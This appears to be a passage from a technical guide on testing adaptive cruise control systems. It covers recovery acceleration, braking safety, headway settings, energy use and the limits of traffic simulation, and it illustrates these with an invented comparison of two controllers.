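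The rule guarantees safety but not a quick recovery. In Jin's numerical example, the highest permitted acceleration is 0.73 m/s² at standstill and falls steadily to zero at 120 km/h. A car accelerating at this limit needs about 63 seconds to reach 90 km/h, so it would fail step 2. Raising the starting value to 2 m/s² would cut the time to about 23 seconds. The theorems place no upper limit on this value, so faster recovery does not compromise safety in Jin's idealised model. A real car takes time to switch from accelerating to braking, which makes stronger acceleration riskier.

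### Two invented controllers

In this invented example, two controllers, Gentle and Brisk, both have a desired headway of 1.2 seconds and a standstill gap of 2 metres.

| | Gentle | Brisk |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration cap | 0.6 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Delay before accelerating | 1 s | 0.5 s |
| Braking cap | 7 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² |
| Delay before braking | 0.3 s | 0.8 s |
| Leader stops from 25 m/s at 6 m/s² | Stops about 32 m behind | Hits the leader at about 48 km/h |
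| Leader recovers from 10 to 25 m/s at 1.5 m/s² | Surplus gap of about 110 m | No surplus gap |

Gentle would pass a test that covered only braking, and Brisk would pass one that covered only recovery. Brisk's fault is more serious because it causes a crash, but Gentle's would affect many more journeys. At 25 m/s, the extra gap Gentle leaves takes 4.4 seconds to pass a fixed point. If 2,000 cars per hour would otherwise leave a jam, and one in 20 left a gap of this size which nobody filled, the outflow would fall to about 1,780 cars per hour. On a road with several lanes, other drivers would fill some of the gaps, but each lane change could force someone to brake.

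Each fault can be corrected without causing the other. Raising Gentle's acceleration cap to 1.1 m/s² would reduce the surplus to just under 25 metres without changing its braking. Correcting Brisk's fault requires a shorter braking delay and a higher braking cap, and neither change affects how it leaves a jam.

### What faster recovery costs

Suppose a car at 25 m/s keeps accelerating for half a second after its leader brakes, and then brakes at 5 m/s². Accelerating at 1 m/s² adds about 2.5 metres to its braking distance, and accelerating at 2 m/s² adds about 5 metres. A maker who raises the acceleration cap should therefore either show that the car switches to braking quickly enough or lengthen the following gap.

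Stronger acceleration can also waste energy in stop-and-go traffic. A car that reaches 15 m/s before it has to brake again has 2.25 times the kinetic energy of one that reaches 10 m/s, although an electric car can recover part of it. Testers should measure the energy use of the tested car and the cars behind it. In a road experiment described in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, three ACC cars drove between two human-driven cars, and the ACC systems worsened both stability and energy efficiency.

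For comfort, step 2 should also record jerk. Passengers may accept an acceleration of 1.5 m/s² that builds up over two seconds but dislike the same acceleration if it begins suddenly. A test that rewarded only quick recovery would encourage abrupt starts.

Hills and heavy loads reduce the acceleration a car can achieve. A 3 percent uphill slope lowers it by about 0.3 m/s² unless the engine has power in reserve. *Empirical Validation of Continuum Traffic Flow Model of Capacity Drop* (2025) notes that at bottlenecks such as tunnels and sags (where a road changes from downhill to uphill), the flow out of a queue is about 10 percent below the flow just after congestion begins. One hypothesis is that very low acceleration at the head of the queue causes this drop, and Japanese road operators have introduced measures to raise that acceleration. Testers should therefore repeat part of step 2 uphill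 with a fully loaded car.

The headway setting needs its own tests. According to *openACC. An open database of car-following experiments* (2020), commercial ACC systems offer headways from about 1 to 2.5 seconds. A longer headway makes string stability easier to achieve, but it can make merging worse. In Kerner's simulations with 2 percent ACC cars, the probability of breakdown rose when the desired headway was raised from 1.3 to 1.5 seconds, and rose again at 2 seconds. If a car merges 20 metres ahead at 25 m/s, a follower with a 1.3-second headway is 12.5 metres short of its target gap. With a 2-second headway, the follower is 30 metres short and therefore brakes for longer.

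Testers can measure this effect on a track. *Effect of Autonomous Driving on Traffic Breakdown in Mixed Traffic Flow* defines the speed drop as the merging car's speed when it moves in minus the follower's lowest speed. The drop grew almost in proportion to how strongly the controller acted to restore its fixed headway, and larger drops made breakdown more likely. Testers could record the drop during the cut-in tests in step 5 with little extra work.

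### How a controller could pass and still harm traffic

*An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026) uses the US06 drive cycle, a standard profile of aggressive driving, to test cars that exchange data by radio. Disturbances grew along the line of cars with a headway of 0.2 seconds but not with 0.5 seconds. A fixed, published cycle makes results like these easy to compare, but a maker could tune a controller to it, and a network trained on it might do well on it and badly on other profiles. The authority could instead publish the permitted ranges of speed and acceleration and choose the profile at random on the day of the test.

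Makers could also reduce the measured surplus by lengthening the desired headway. If Gentle's desired headway were 2.5 seconds instead of 1.2, its surplus in the example would fall from about 110 to 90 metres, but the car would arrive no sooner, so testers should also measure how many seconds after the leader the car passes a fixed point further along the road.

Software updates can make a result out of date. Steps 1, 2 and 5 are short enough to repeat for each update that changes how the car follows others. The simulations need repeating only if one of those results changes by more than it normally varies between runs. The tester should keep the old software and the random numbers used in the simulations to test both versions in the same traffic.

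The simulator may be the largest source of error. Testers may have to replace a controller that uses camera images with a simpler model, because creating images for every simulated car would be slow. They should first replay the leader's speeds from step 2 and check that the simplified car reproduces the measured delay, surplus gap and overshoot. Good agreement in steady following would not be enough, because the model that Gunter and colleagues fitted to real cars underestimated how much a slowdown grew in their platoon.

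The simulated road also affects the results. In *A Second Order Model of Capacity Drop at Expressway Lane-Drop Bottlenecks* (2025), lower acceleration produced a larger capacity drop where a lane ended, but lengthening the bottleneck reduced the drop from 26 to 7 percent without any change to the cars. *Capacity drop accounting for microscopic vehicle interaction effects* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of jams in which differences in acceleration between cars had little effect on the capacity drop. Testers should therefore run a controller on several road layouts and compare it with human drivers on each.

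A simulation's merging rules can make a controller look better than it is. In Kerner and Klenov's model, a merging car enters midway between two others and immediately matches the speed of the car ahead, a rule they chose to limit the disturbance. Real drivers often merge more slowly or closer to the car behind. If the tested controller brakes sharply when they do, the simulation would underestimate how often the controller causes a traffic breakdown.

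People may also use the system differently from how simulations assume. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* cites early simulations in which flow improved by 13 percent when 40 percent of cars used ACC with a one-second headway. In a later road study with eight drivers and four ACC models, the systems kept longer headways in dense traffic than the drivers did, which suggests lower capacity. Steps 3 and 4 should therefore use the headways that owners choose, and testers should repeat both steps if those choices change.
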